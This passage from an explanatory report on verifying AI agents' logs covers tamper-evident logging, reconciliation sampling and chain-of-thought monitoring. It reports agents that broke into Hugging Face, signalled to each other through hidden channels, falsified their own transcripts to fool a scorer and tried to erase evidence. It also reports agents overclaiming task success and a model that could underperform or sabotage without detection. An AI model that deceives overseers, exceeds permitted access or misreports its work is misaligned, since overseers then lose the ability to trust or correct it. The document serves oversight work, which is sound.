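A checkpoint protects only the entries made before it. *Agent Flight Recorder* gives figures for an agent that takes one action per second and publishes a checkpoint every 100 actions on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. Someone who seized the system could rewrite at most the last 100 seconds of entries. The projected cost was $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a low-fee network built on Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. With a checkpoint every 1,000 actions, the cost on the low-fee network fell to 23 cents, but the period open to rewriting grew to about 17 minutes.

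At these prices, cost hardly justifies infrequent checkpoints. Deliberate delay is a bigger concern, because a firm might postpone a checkpoint until it has altered the log to hide an embarrassing incident. Someone outside the firm has to watch for late checkpoints. A contract could set the schedule and treat a missed checkpoint as a breach in itself.

A blockchain is often unnecessary. *Agent Flight Recorder* compares it with a signed digest, a transparency log and a timestamping authority, which certifies that a fingerprint existed at a given time. These alternatives all require the parties to agree beforehand on whom to trust. A firm and its regulator can usually agree on this, so it is simpler for the firm to send the regulator a fingerprint every day or hour. A blockchain is more useful in a dispute between companies that never chose a neutral third party.

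The system's developers also tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events to test what each layer could detect. The hash chain revealed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions they tried. It missed changes to the final entry because there was no later entry to reveal them. Neither the chain nor the Merkle tree detected a second, conflicting version of the log, but the outside checkpoints detected it every time.

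Once an outsider has the checkpoint, the firm can rewrite earlier entries undetected only if that outsider colludes or loses the checkpoint. The firm can still destroy the entries, and the checkpoint can't restore them because a fingerprint does not contain the data behind it. If the log is gone and no other copy exists, the checkpoint shows that a log existed but not what it contained.

### Keys replaced after every entry

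Sometimes a machine cannot reach an outsider for hours or days, and an intruder may take it over in the meantime. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a cheap way to protect the entries it wrote before the break-in. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key. For entry number *j*, with encrypted contents C*j* and type W*j*, the logging machine computes

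Y*j* = H(Y*j*−1, C*j*, W*j*)

Z*j* = MAC(A*j*, Y*j*)

A*j*+1 = H(A*j*)

The first line is an ordinary hash chain. In the second, a message authentication code (MAC) acts as a fingerprint that nobody can compute without the current key, A*j*. The third line hashes the current key to make the next one, and the machine then destroys the current key.

An intruder who arrives after entry 4 finds only the key for entry 5. Forging entry 2 would require that entry's key, which the intruder cannot recover because the hash function cannot be reversed. The intruder can delete old entries but cannot forge replacements. The trusted machine can recompute every key from the starting one, so it will detect the gap at the next contact. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logging machine also writes a closing entry and destroys the last key when a log ends, so that an intruder cannot cut the log short and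 close it at an earlier point.

From entry 5 onwards the intruder can write anything. Whoever runs the trusted machine could also forge entries, old or new, because that machine can compute all the keys. The scheme also assumes that the logging machine is honest until someone breaks into it. Crosby and Wallach criticise that assumption, and it is poorly suited to a firm that intends to cheat, since the firm could save a copy of the starting key on the first day and rewrite the log whenever it liked. Replacing keys is better suited to an agent that goes wrong halfway through a task, provided that the agent never had access to the earlier keys.

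Schneier and Kelsey say the scheme is worth using only where there is no fast, reliable connection to the trusted machine. Most agents run on servers that are always online, so it is simpler to send each entry to an outsider as the software writes it. Where several machines keep logs, each can also periodically record the latest fingerprints of the others' logs. To rewrite its own log, a firm would then have to alter the logs of its customers or suppliers too.

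### Attested execution

All of these techniques protect entries that already exist, while attested execution provides evidence about which program wrote them. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the computer's owner cannot easily inspect or alter. The hardware then signs a statement containing a fingerprint of the program. If that fingerprint matches the one for a published version, an outsider has good evidence that the published program ran unmodified.

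*Agent Flight Recorder* proposes running the agent's tool gateway this way, though its developers have not built it. A verifier would no longer have to trust the firm's word that the recorder was switched on, and the firm could not drop entries by quietly editing the logging code. But the statement covers only the program inside the sealed area. The firm could run a second agent outside it, or give the first agent another route to the internet. Someone who obtained the hardware's signing key could forge the statement itself. The monitor also has to read the published program to check that it logs what the rule requires, because attestation would confirm that the recorder had run even if it was badly designed.

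### Valid chains over false logs

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether a hash chain can reveal false records when the program that writes the log is dishonest from the start. They added a hash chain to the log of a coding harness, the program that carries out a model's tool calls and records the run, and then made the harness write falsely. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence that the model had never produced. In this test, which Zhao cites, the chain verified on all 28 runs because the harness computed each fingerprint after the falsehood was in place.

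The researchers kept a second log through a process outside the harness's control. This log recorded the traffic between the harness and the model, the programs the harness started, and the files that changed. Checking each log against the other exposed all 28 falsifications.

That was an easy test, because the researchers knew what they had planted. For a harder one, they fixed their matching rules before collecting 84 new runs with another vendor's model. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for added or rewritten text raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier set, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exemptions named in advance it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs. That number fell to one after the researchers added exemptions, some of them written after reading those logs. A monitor who adopts the method should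 expect some tuning for each log format, and should finish it before receiving the logs to be checked.

Careful reading was a weak substitute for protecting the log. Three AI models checked individual logs for alterations. One detected 85% of the alterations but also flagged 42% of the unaltered logs. The model that best distinguished altered from unaltered logs detected 49% and wrongly flagged 5%. A panel of human readers detected 37%.

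The second log also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, rejects some of the model's replies, such as those with several tool calls, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of its 28 runs in the harder test, and the resulting logs looked complete. Dai and colleagues also inspected 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept append-only logs, but the frameworks wrote those logs themselves.

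The operator of the second log could also rewrite it. For the 84 runs, the researchers obtained the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy matched the second log exactly. That is strong evidence that the log was not altered if the monitored party is the firm using the agent, but weaker evidence if it is the provider, because the copies are the provider's own records. The experiments also covered only coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so they provide little evidence about an agent that works for days across several companies' systems.

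### Entries lost by accident

A log can lose entries without anyone tampering with it. When Jing had several processes write to one log at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. The system did not report the loss. It had recorded every step in the main benchmark, where actions ran one after another, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. Many agents run several tool calls at once and could lose records this way.

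The remedy was a lock that lets one process write at a time and forces each record onto the disk. It eliminated the losses in repeated tests with up to eight writers, but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. *Agent Flight Recorder* similarly passes simultaneous actions through a single writer that numbers them.

Jing also found that the software silently skipped damaged lines when reading the log, so nobody would learn of them unless a separate check counted them. A monitor should ask for that count and for a test under the load the agent actually produces. Neither a chain nor a checkpoint will help if the software computes the fingerprints from whatever reached the disk.

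### Privacy and retention

A detailed log of an office agent contains names, private messages and clients' documents. Each outsider who holds a copy is another possible source of a leak. Privacy law may also require the firm to delete some of this material, but a hash chain is designed to reveal deletions.

The usual solution is to chain only fingerprints of the entries and store their contents separately in encrypted form. The firm can then erase an entry by destroying the key to its contents, and the chain still verifies. But in *Agent Flight Recorder*, each entry's key is derived from a key for its whole batch, so the contents remain recoverable until the firm destroys the batch key too. The paper does not claim that such erasure satisfies European data protection law. It says compliance depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining metadata reveals.

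Separate keys also limit what an auditor can read. An auditor investigating three emails out of a thousand can receive just three keys. But this relies on the firm's cooperation. If a court orders the firm to surrender the batch key, every entry in that batch becomes readable. Schneier and Kelsey tie each key to the type of entry, so a reader cleared for one type cannot decrypt another.

Crosby and Wallach describe a way to delete log entries that have passed their retention date, under an agreed rule, and prove that nothing else was deleted. A firm could then delete everything older than six months without leaving a gap that looks like tampering. The rule must be set beforehand, and a monitor who has opened a case needs the power to suspend it.

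These protections add modest processing time and storage. *Agent Flight Recorder*'s full set took about 48 millionths of a second per event and raised storage from 272 to 512 bytes. An outside log needs more space because it duplicates content. Dai and colleagues' outside log needed at least 1.08 times the space of the logs it checked, and 2.78 times in the form they stored it. Searching also slows down as a log grows. At 50,000 lines, Jing's system took 676 milliseconds to find its oldest record, and 228 after a redesign. Zhao recommends that the second record keep only the fields that the decision rule needs. For the policy on emailed attachments, those are the sender, the recipient, the time and the attachment's fingerprint, so the outsider never has to hold the documents.

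## Test whether anything is missing

Even if nobody can alter a log unnoticed, its writer may have left events out. A monitor finds those gaps by comparing the log, entry by entry, with another record of the same events. Accountants call this reconciliation and routinely use it to check a firm's cash book against its bank statement. With AI agents, much of the effort goes into finding a second record that is as independent of the log's writer as the bank statement is of the firm.

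### Match two records in both directions

For an agent that emails documents, the mail gateway's log can be the second record if the people under audit don't run the gateway. An agent that buys supplies leaves records with the payment company, and one that edits public web pages leaves them in the host's edit history. Public pages can be altered later, though. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, discussing a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes an agent that edited its earlier public activity to look harmless after human reviewers had challenged it. After such an edit, the page no longer counts as an independent record, but a copy that someone else made beforehand would.

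The monitor should take a checkpoint of the firm's log before showing the firm the outside record from the gateway. Otherwise, the firm can add any entries its own log lacks.

The auditor then checks each log against the other. Looking up the gateway's entries in the agent's log finds emails that the agent's log omits. The reverse check finds entries for emails that never left, or that left by another route. Comparing totals can miss these discrepancies, because both logs may list fifty emails even if the agent's log omits a real one and includes an invented one.

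A test of completeness has to start from an outside record, such as the gateway's, and check that its entries appear in the agent's log. Sampling from the agent's log instead is an easy mistake. Checking those entries against the gateway can expose false entries but never missing ones, because a missing entry can't be sampled.

Many gaps have ordinary explanations. The gateway may log an email twice because the first delivery failed. An email sent at 23:59 on 31 March may reach the gateway in April. A person may have used the agent's account, as in Zhao's State E. The monitor should accept an explanation only if some record supports it, such as the gateway's retry number. It should also decide beforehand which kinds of explanation it will accept, so that it isn't tempted to invent a new exemption for each awkward entry. It should keep any gap that no record explains in the count and include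 it in the report.

### How many items to trace

If software can match every entry, the monitor has no reason to sample. But records often have no common identifier, so someone has to search long transcripts to find each event. In that case, the monitor can trace a random sample of entries.

Suppose that a share *m* of the events in the outside record is missing from the firm's log. A randomly drawn event is in the log with probability 1 − *m*, and *n* of them are all in the log with probability (1 − *m*)^*n*. If the monitor traces *n* events and finds every one, the 95% upper bound is the value of *m* at which such a clean result would happen only one time in twenty:

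(1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a hundred events are traced without a miss, the upper bound is about 3%, and with three hundred it is about 1%. In a record of 70,000 messages, 3% is 2,100, so a clean sample of a hundred still leaves room for many missing messages.

The same equation gives the sample needed to catch at least one bad item, whether it is a missing entry or an unapproved email. If a share *f* of the items is bad, the monitor has a 95% chance of drawing at least one after

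*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *f*)

items, rounded up. That means 59 items if 5% are bad, 299 if 1% are bad and 2,995 if 0.1% are bad.

Those sample sizes are enough only if the reviewer recognises every bad item they see. The human panel in *Hearsay* recognised only 37%. At that rate, reviewers would need to check about 809 items rather than 299 to catch a fault that affects 1% of items.

The formulas suit long lists and claims about rates. The claim about the March emails covers every email, and if one of the fifty-one is bad, the monitor has to draw forty-nine to have a 95% chance of including it, so the monitor might as well check them all.

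One miss in a sample of a hundred raises the bound from about 3% to about 4.7%. (The monitor solves (1 − *m*)^*n* + *nm*(1 − *m*)^(*n*−1) = 0.05, which allows for at most one miss.) The monitor has to draw the sample itself, at random, after the firm has fixed its log. The bound doesn't hold if the firm picks the items or learns which ones the monitor picked before the log is fixed.

### When the outside list has gaps of its own

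Both formulas describe the list from which the monitor samples. They provide no information about events that never reached it.

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 emails. It sends 800 through the gateway and logs them all, but sends the other 200 by a route that bypasses the gateway and leaves them out of its log. The monitor checks 300 gateway entries against the agent's log, finds all of them there, and concludes that at most 1% of the agent's emails are missing from the log. The true figure is 20%. Checking all 800 gateway entries would also fail to reveal the missing 200.

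If the outside record covers a share *c* of all the events, the upper bound on the missing share becomes

(1 − *c*) + *c* × 3/*n*

With *c* at 95% and 300 clean traces, the bound is about 6%, and 5 points come from events outside the list. A larger sample shrinks only the remaining 1 point. If *c* is unknown, there is no bound. Network rules that make the gateway impossible to bypass therefore help the monitor more than a thousand extra traces.

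A third record can help estimate *c*. If the recipients' mail servers hold fifty of the agent's emails and the gateway logged forty of them, the gateway probably covers about 80% of the agent's emails. That estimate is too high if the emails that avoid the gateway also tend to go to recipients who keep no records, as somebody hiding emails would arrange.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best public example of such a test comes from July 2026, when agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents with tasks they could not solve began looking for ways to cheat.

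OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated by leaving messages in an internal store of software packages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Most ran on an internal research model, and a few on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their separate investigations by matching stolen credentials. At first, neither company knew that the other was investigating the same events. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. Its investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package store.

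OpenAI then invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI set the study period as 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the transcripts the researchers read dated from 7 July or later.

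OpenAI said it chose 26 June as the start date because an agent first gained administrator access to the package store that day. The researchers had no remit to confirm this. OpenAI said it chose 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. Hugging Face reports cutting off access on the same day, which gives the end date outside support.

Still, choosing a period also leaves records out. OpenAI's report dates the first message-board post to 12 May and describes agents taking over more of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, both outside the window of 7 to 13 July. Even complete transcripts from that week can't support a claim about what OpenAI's agents did over the whole summer.

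### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

The researchers worked from a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and a set of transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI supplied both records, so neither is independent if OpenAI is the monitored party. If the agents are the monitored party, the board is a record they made themselves, though they wrote it for one another. A separate system recorded the transcripts, so each record could reveal gaps in the other.

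The first transcripts were a poor sample of the incident. OpenAI initially provided about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of known intrusion steps. A set assembled that way over-represents agents whose conduct OpenAI already recognised.

To see how much the records left out, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers traced three of those to the agents that wrote them.

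OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six of the fifteen. A trace can fail because the search missed an entry that exists, so a monitor who treats every failure as a missing entry will overestimate how much is missing. The sample was also very small, and three hits in fifteen are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the test with 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. After allowing for failed searches, it estimated the set's coverage at roughly 30%.

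So about 70% of the relevant activity was missing. The researchers had already written in a draft that they might have missed important events. They had asked for broader data on 3 August, and OpenAI had replied that reconstructing all of it would take substantial extra time. After the tracing tests, OpenAI invited them back in mid-August and provided 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that had touched the main board. Including the earlier transcripts and allowing for overlap, the researchers then had about 1,300.

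They learned only on this visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If they had stopped at 285, they would have published without their most important finding about the evidence. OpenAI deserves some credit because it ran the larger test itself and the result reflected poorly on the data it had chosen.

Anyone could also state the new search in one line and run it again, because it covered every agent that used the board between two given dates. A search for agents that showed signs of intrusion would depend on the searcher's idea of what intrusion looks like.

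### Tracing a hundred messages

The researchers then drew a new random sample of 100 messages from 7 to 13 July, excluding files, and AI systems searched every transcript for the action that wrote each message. The researchers reported these results.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
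| Found the agent, but a system reset had wiped that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found an agent whose script probably sent the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

The rows add up to 101, but the text describes 100 messages, so one row is presumably off by one. The error hardly affects the conclusions, and readers can find it only because the researchers published the breakdown.

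They drew two estimates from these results. Agents in the set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board, but the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it, because many were incomplete. A monitor could have a transcript for almost every agent and still be missing the relevant ten minutes.

The arithmetic supports the estimate about agents, but by a smaller margin than "well over" suggests. With one miss in a hundred, the 95% upper bound on the missing share is 4.7%, so coverage is at least 95.3%. This calculation treats five "likely" or "probable" attributions as correct. If all five were wrong, the best estimate would drop to 94 or 95%.

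Seven messages had no located action, which gives an upper bound of about 12.7% on the share of activity missing, so the sample alone is compatible with as little as 87% having been captured. From the timing of the resets, the researchers also estimated that 3 to 4% of these agents' activity had been lost to resets, which fits the results of the trace.

A reset erased the recent part of an agent's transcript and returned its memory to an earlier state, but two messages it had sent during that time stayed on the board. The agent noticed these messages under its name and did not remember sending them. Without this second record, nobody would have known that the transcript was missing those minutes.

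Sampling messages also gives more weight to agents that post often. An agent that posted 500 messages was far more likely to appear in the sample than one that posted twice, and an agent that only read the board could not appear at all. The 95% figure therefore describes activity on the board and does not directly measure the share of agents. To estimate that share, the researchers would have needed to sample from a list of every agent OpenAI had launched.

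### Activity outside the sampled board

The sample came from one board, but the agents also communicated through other parts of the package store and passed files to one another through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication inside the store during the period. Wijk and colleagues thought this was consistent with what they had seen, but they had not checked it carefully. Their scans of the transcripts suggested that only a small minority of communication happened elsewhere.

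Those scans could cover only the available transcripts. An agent that communicated solely through another channel would not have matched the search for the main board, so it would probably not have been in the set, and it would have left no message in the sample. If OpenAI's 95% estimate is right, combining it with the 4.7% bound means that agents outside the set could account for up to about 9.5% of communication inside the store. The real figure may well be much lower. But most of the 9.5% bound depends on the monitored party's own estimate, which a larger sample from the main board would not improve.

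OpenAI reports that on 20 July its staff disabled 311 repositories in the store that agents had used for messages. This is consistent with the 95% estimate if most of those repositories carried little traffic or came into use after 13 July. A count of messages by repository and date would show whether they did.

### Reconstructing the missing times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times within its limits of time and computing power. This is a serious gap because reconciliation often depends on timing, such as when a monitor checks whether an approval came before an email.

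The researchers estimated the times of an agent's steps from moments when the agent saw the time, such as in a date that a command returned. They spaced the steps between two such moments evenly. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes of the true time.

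The test could hide only known times, which tend to cluster, so it mostly measured the method where it works best. The worst error was about nine hours, in a stretch with few known times. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, half of them between the known points, and the estimates for those were right to within a few minutes. The method is accurate enough to follow how the attack unfolded over five days, but not to prove that a particular approval preceded a particular action in a sparse part of a transcript.

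### Falsified entries and OpenAI's statement about them

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, where the recorded command or result differed from what happened. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because their automated search missed at least one agent they knew had falsified tool calls. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts.

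A hash chain over these transcripts would have verified perfectly, as it did over the false logs in *Hearsay*.

OpenAI acknowledged in its report that its models sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs and logs. It added that none of the attempts it had observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". The two statements are compatible because the second covers only observed attempts and their effect on those particular logs.

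| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which attempts | Those OpenAI observed when it reviewed training and evaluation runs | Those they found in about 1,300 transcripts from one week |
| Which records | The logs that OpenAI's graders or monitors "ultimately see" | The transcripts that OpenAI gave them |
| Result | No observed attempt affected those logs | At least 96 transcripts contained falsified tool calls |
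| Left open | Attempts that OpenAI did not observe | Subtler or larger falsification; changes after 13 July |

The part about graders is easy to accept for ExploitGym. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not set up any model to check how agents solved the task, so there was no such grader to deceive. The part about monitors is harder to accept. If OpenAI's monitors read the same transcripts that the researchers received, 96 of the records they read contained false entries, and OpenAI's sentence is hard to defend unless "affected" means only changing entries already written. If the monitors read a log captured by another system, both statements can be true.

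The two documents don't contain enough information to answer the question. OpenAI could settle it by naming the log its monitors read and letting someone compare the 96 transcripts with that log.

The researchers acknowledged that a sufficiently skilful falsification might leave no sign in the transcript. They thought this unlikely because they would have expected to see attempts of intermediate skill, between the crude tests and a perfect forgery. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the agents practised where the researchers could see, and the researchers had not searched the board thoroughly for boasts of success. A record made outside the machines the agents could reach, such as a log of network traffic, would be better evidence than the absence of forgeries of intermediate skill.

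The researchers could not rule out deletions either. Agents had tried to remove or edit messages on the board, and had tried much harder to erase the parts of their transcripts that showed cheating. The researchers saw no attempt succeed by 13 July. But by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. The researchers had no transcripts from those last days. They judged it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, partly because the agents had little reason to. An outside checkpoint from the evening of 13 July would have let them test that judgement.

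Hugging Face's server logs would have helped with several of these doubts because OpenAI didn't write them, though its agents may have reached some of Hugging Face's machines. A monitor could sample hostile requests from the logs and try to trace each one to an OpenAI transcript. Any request that matched no transcript would point to a missing transcript, a missing piece of one, or another attacker.

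### What outsiders could find in public records

Other OpenAI agents left traces outside the company's control. The software developer Simon Willison describes how agents on what seemed to be a web-research test discovered that they could edit public wikis and exchanged thousands of messages there over several weeks. Outside researchers collected the messages and published them for anyone to search. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that OpenAI had apparently chosen not to disclose the episode.

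Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the outside researchers had found signs of agent activity both before and after the period in their original report. That period reflected only how far they had searched. Tracing within the METR and Redwood dataset could not have revealed this additional activity, because that dataset began with a different board.

Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) relied entirely on public data in *Rogue Agents Investigation*. Their firm, Asymmetric Security, spent 48 hours examining reported activity by OpenAI agents that had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September. Archived requests and public scan reports showed agents reaching test versions of several organisations' websites, including that of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Some of those requests returned data, all of it public as far as the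 firm knew. The records also showed agents probing for exposed configuration files and trying to make a US education database return more than it should. The firm did not verify that any of those attempts had succeeded.

They could not determine whether agents had obtained sensitive data. Public information alone was not enough to rule that out, and some of the methods the agents used to get around their restrictions had erased records or made them inaccessible.

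The METR and Redwood researchers had nearly complete transcripts for one week, all from OpenAI. Majid and colleagues had seven months of records that OpenAI had not selected, but nobody had tried to make those records complete. A web archive keeps only what it happens to visit or what someone submits. Without a list of all the agents' requests, they had nothing to sample from and could not use 3/*n* or any other formula to estimate how much was missing.

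Even so, one authenticated request to a government test site would disprove a claim that the agents never left their permitted area. A monitor with access to OpenAI's transcripts could also start from public records and search the transcripts for the agent that made each archived request. The larger the share of requests without a match, the less the monitor could trust the transcripts.

To decide about sensitive data, a monitor would need to compare the websites' own server logs with OpenAI's transcripts, checking each for entries missing from the other. It would have to request the logs quickly, because records get deleted. One wiki message the firm examined, from 21 June, survives only as a copy because an administrator later deleted the page. A website that keeps its logs for six months would already have discarded most of those from March by the time the firm published its findings on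 1 October.

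## Weigh what AI systems say about themselves and each other

When a website has deleted its logs, or nobody kept a second record, a monitor may have little evidence except what AI systems wrote about the work. An agent usually ends a task with a report to its user. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and some monitors ask another AI system to read the material and give an opinion. These texts contain only what a model generated, whereas a mail gateway logs a delivery whether or not the agent mentions it. The texts' value depends on how often they match what happened and which way they tend to err.

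### The agent's closing report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' closing reports with logs of real software work. They used a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents, and 5,115 of the sessions had both a report and a log. The harness logged each tool call, so the agent wrote the report but not the log.

A language model first split each report into separate claims about actions ("edited the settings file"), things the agent had left alone, and outcomes ("all tests pass"). If a claim named a file or command, a simple text rule matched it to the first log entry containing that name. A claim to have left a file alone held up if no log entry touched it. For the remaining claims, just over half of the total, a language model looked through the session's actions for one that fitted. The researchers then calculated

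omission = 1 − (log entries that a claim matched ÷ all log entries)

The mean was 0.906, so the average report referred to about one action in eleven.

Much of that omission is due to brevity. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so a four-claim report on a 59-action session would have an omission score of at least 0.93 even if every claim were true. "I read the twelve test files" would count as one action, although *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a report can combine several steps. A monitor therefore shouldn't treat the omission score of 0.906 as a measure of concealment. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code.

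The figure does mean that a report can't replace the log. When a model inferred from the report alone which types of action the agent had taken, its mean F1 score was 0.20. In the 2,327 sessions with a stated plan, the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. If an agent planned to get approval before sending an email, a mention of approval in its report is weak evidence that anyone approved the email.

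About a third of the claims concerned outcomes, which an action log often can't confirm. A log may show that the agent ran the tests, but it doesn't show that the bug is gone. It can still expose unsupported claims. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log contained only file reads and text searches. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to a shared server, but its log contained no such command. To support an outcome claim, the monitor needs the test output from a record the agent didn't write, or must rerun the test.

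Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were false, but their method failed. They checked by hand 99 of the claims that the language model had compared with the log. The model had marked 67% of them as supported, but the human reader found support for only 36%. The model had wrongly marked 37 claims as supported and seven as unsupported. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from its overall figure of 35.3% unsupported claims, which is probably too low. Anyone who plans to use a model to compare reports with logs should run the same hand check first.

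Errors in reports mostly favour the agent. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents that build or improve other agents, and compared their final reports with the record of their work. All nine reports that the record did not support were claims that the work was complete. In some of them, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. None of the 21 reports in which agents admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the record. By the sampling formula for a clean result, up to about 13% of such admissions could still be wrong. Even so, it makes sense to spend most of the checking time on claims of success.

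*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes, not of all sessions. The paper also quotes the AI developer Anthropic as admitting that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". If an agent has delegated work to a subagent, the monitor therefore needs the subagent's log as well.

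### Written reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The text is faithful if it includes what drove the answer, and monitorable if a reader can detect misbehaviour from it. A text that leaves out most of the computation may still include a sentence that reveals a violation.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Experiments in 2023, on models that predate today's reasoning models, showed that biased prompts could change answers without the models mentioning the bias. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

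*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with published weights. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. They also varied by type of hint and were as low as 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency. The scoring method affects these figures too. In Young's earlier work, three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

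Young used a keyword count and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A monitor who receives only the answers therefore misses most of this evidence. Deployers may not have the full reasoning either. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied included separate reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that the reasoning had been summarized.

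Reading a model's reasoning is still worthwhile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors with access to the reasoning do far better than those that see only actions and outputs. It describes most frontier reasoning models as fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. Longer reasoning also tended to be easier to monitor.

But many tests may make monitoring look easier than it is. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared two ways of influencing seven frontier models. When the prompt openly told a model to favour an option, a monitor detected 60–94% of the resulting changes in behaviour, even if the model was told to hide them. When the same influence was only implicit in the task, detection fell by 41 to 46 percentage points in two of the four settings. An office agent that follows a bad incentive in its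 task may well be closer to the second case.

A model may not make its reasoning clear enough for a monitor, even on a problem too hard to solve without writing the steps down. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested the argument that a model can't hide its reasoning on such problems. It studied four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families and found monitoring failures at all three levels of necessity it examined.

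The detection rate determines how much a clean result raises a monitor's confidence. Suppose again that a monitor is 80% confident of compliance and wrongly flags 5% of compliant agents. If it catches 80% of violators by reading their reasoning, a clean result raises its confidence to 95%, compared with 86% if it catches only 40%. An incriminating passage is more useful than a clean result because the monitor can use it to decide which action to look for in the gateway's log.

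### GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform undetected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors.

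OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking reasoning. The Stack reports that OpenAI still calls the decrease "substantial" in its system card, a detailed account of the model's testing. OpenAI also found significantly lower monitorability at most output lengths when the monitor had the full context. OpenAI had a commercial reason to play this down, which makes the admission more credible.

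The same overview describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. That comparison is hard to interpret if Astra's misbehaviour is harder to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that both models misbehaved on 1% of tasks, and the monitors caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's. Astra would then receive half as many flags without behaving any better. The real difference in detection may be much smaller, but OpenAI needs to measure it before concluding from the drop in flags that Astra behaves better.

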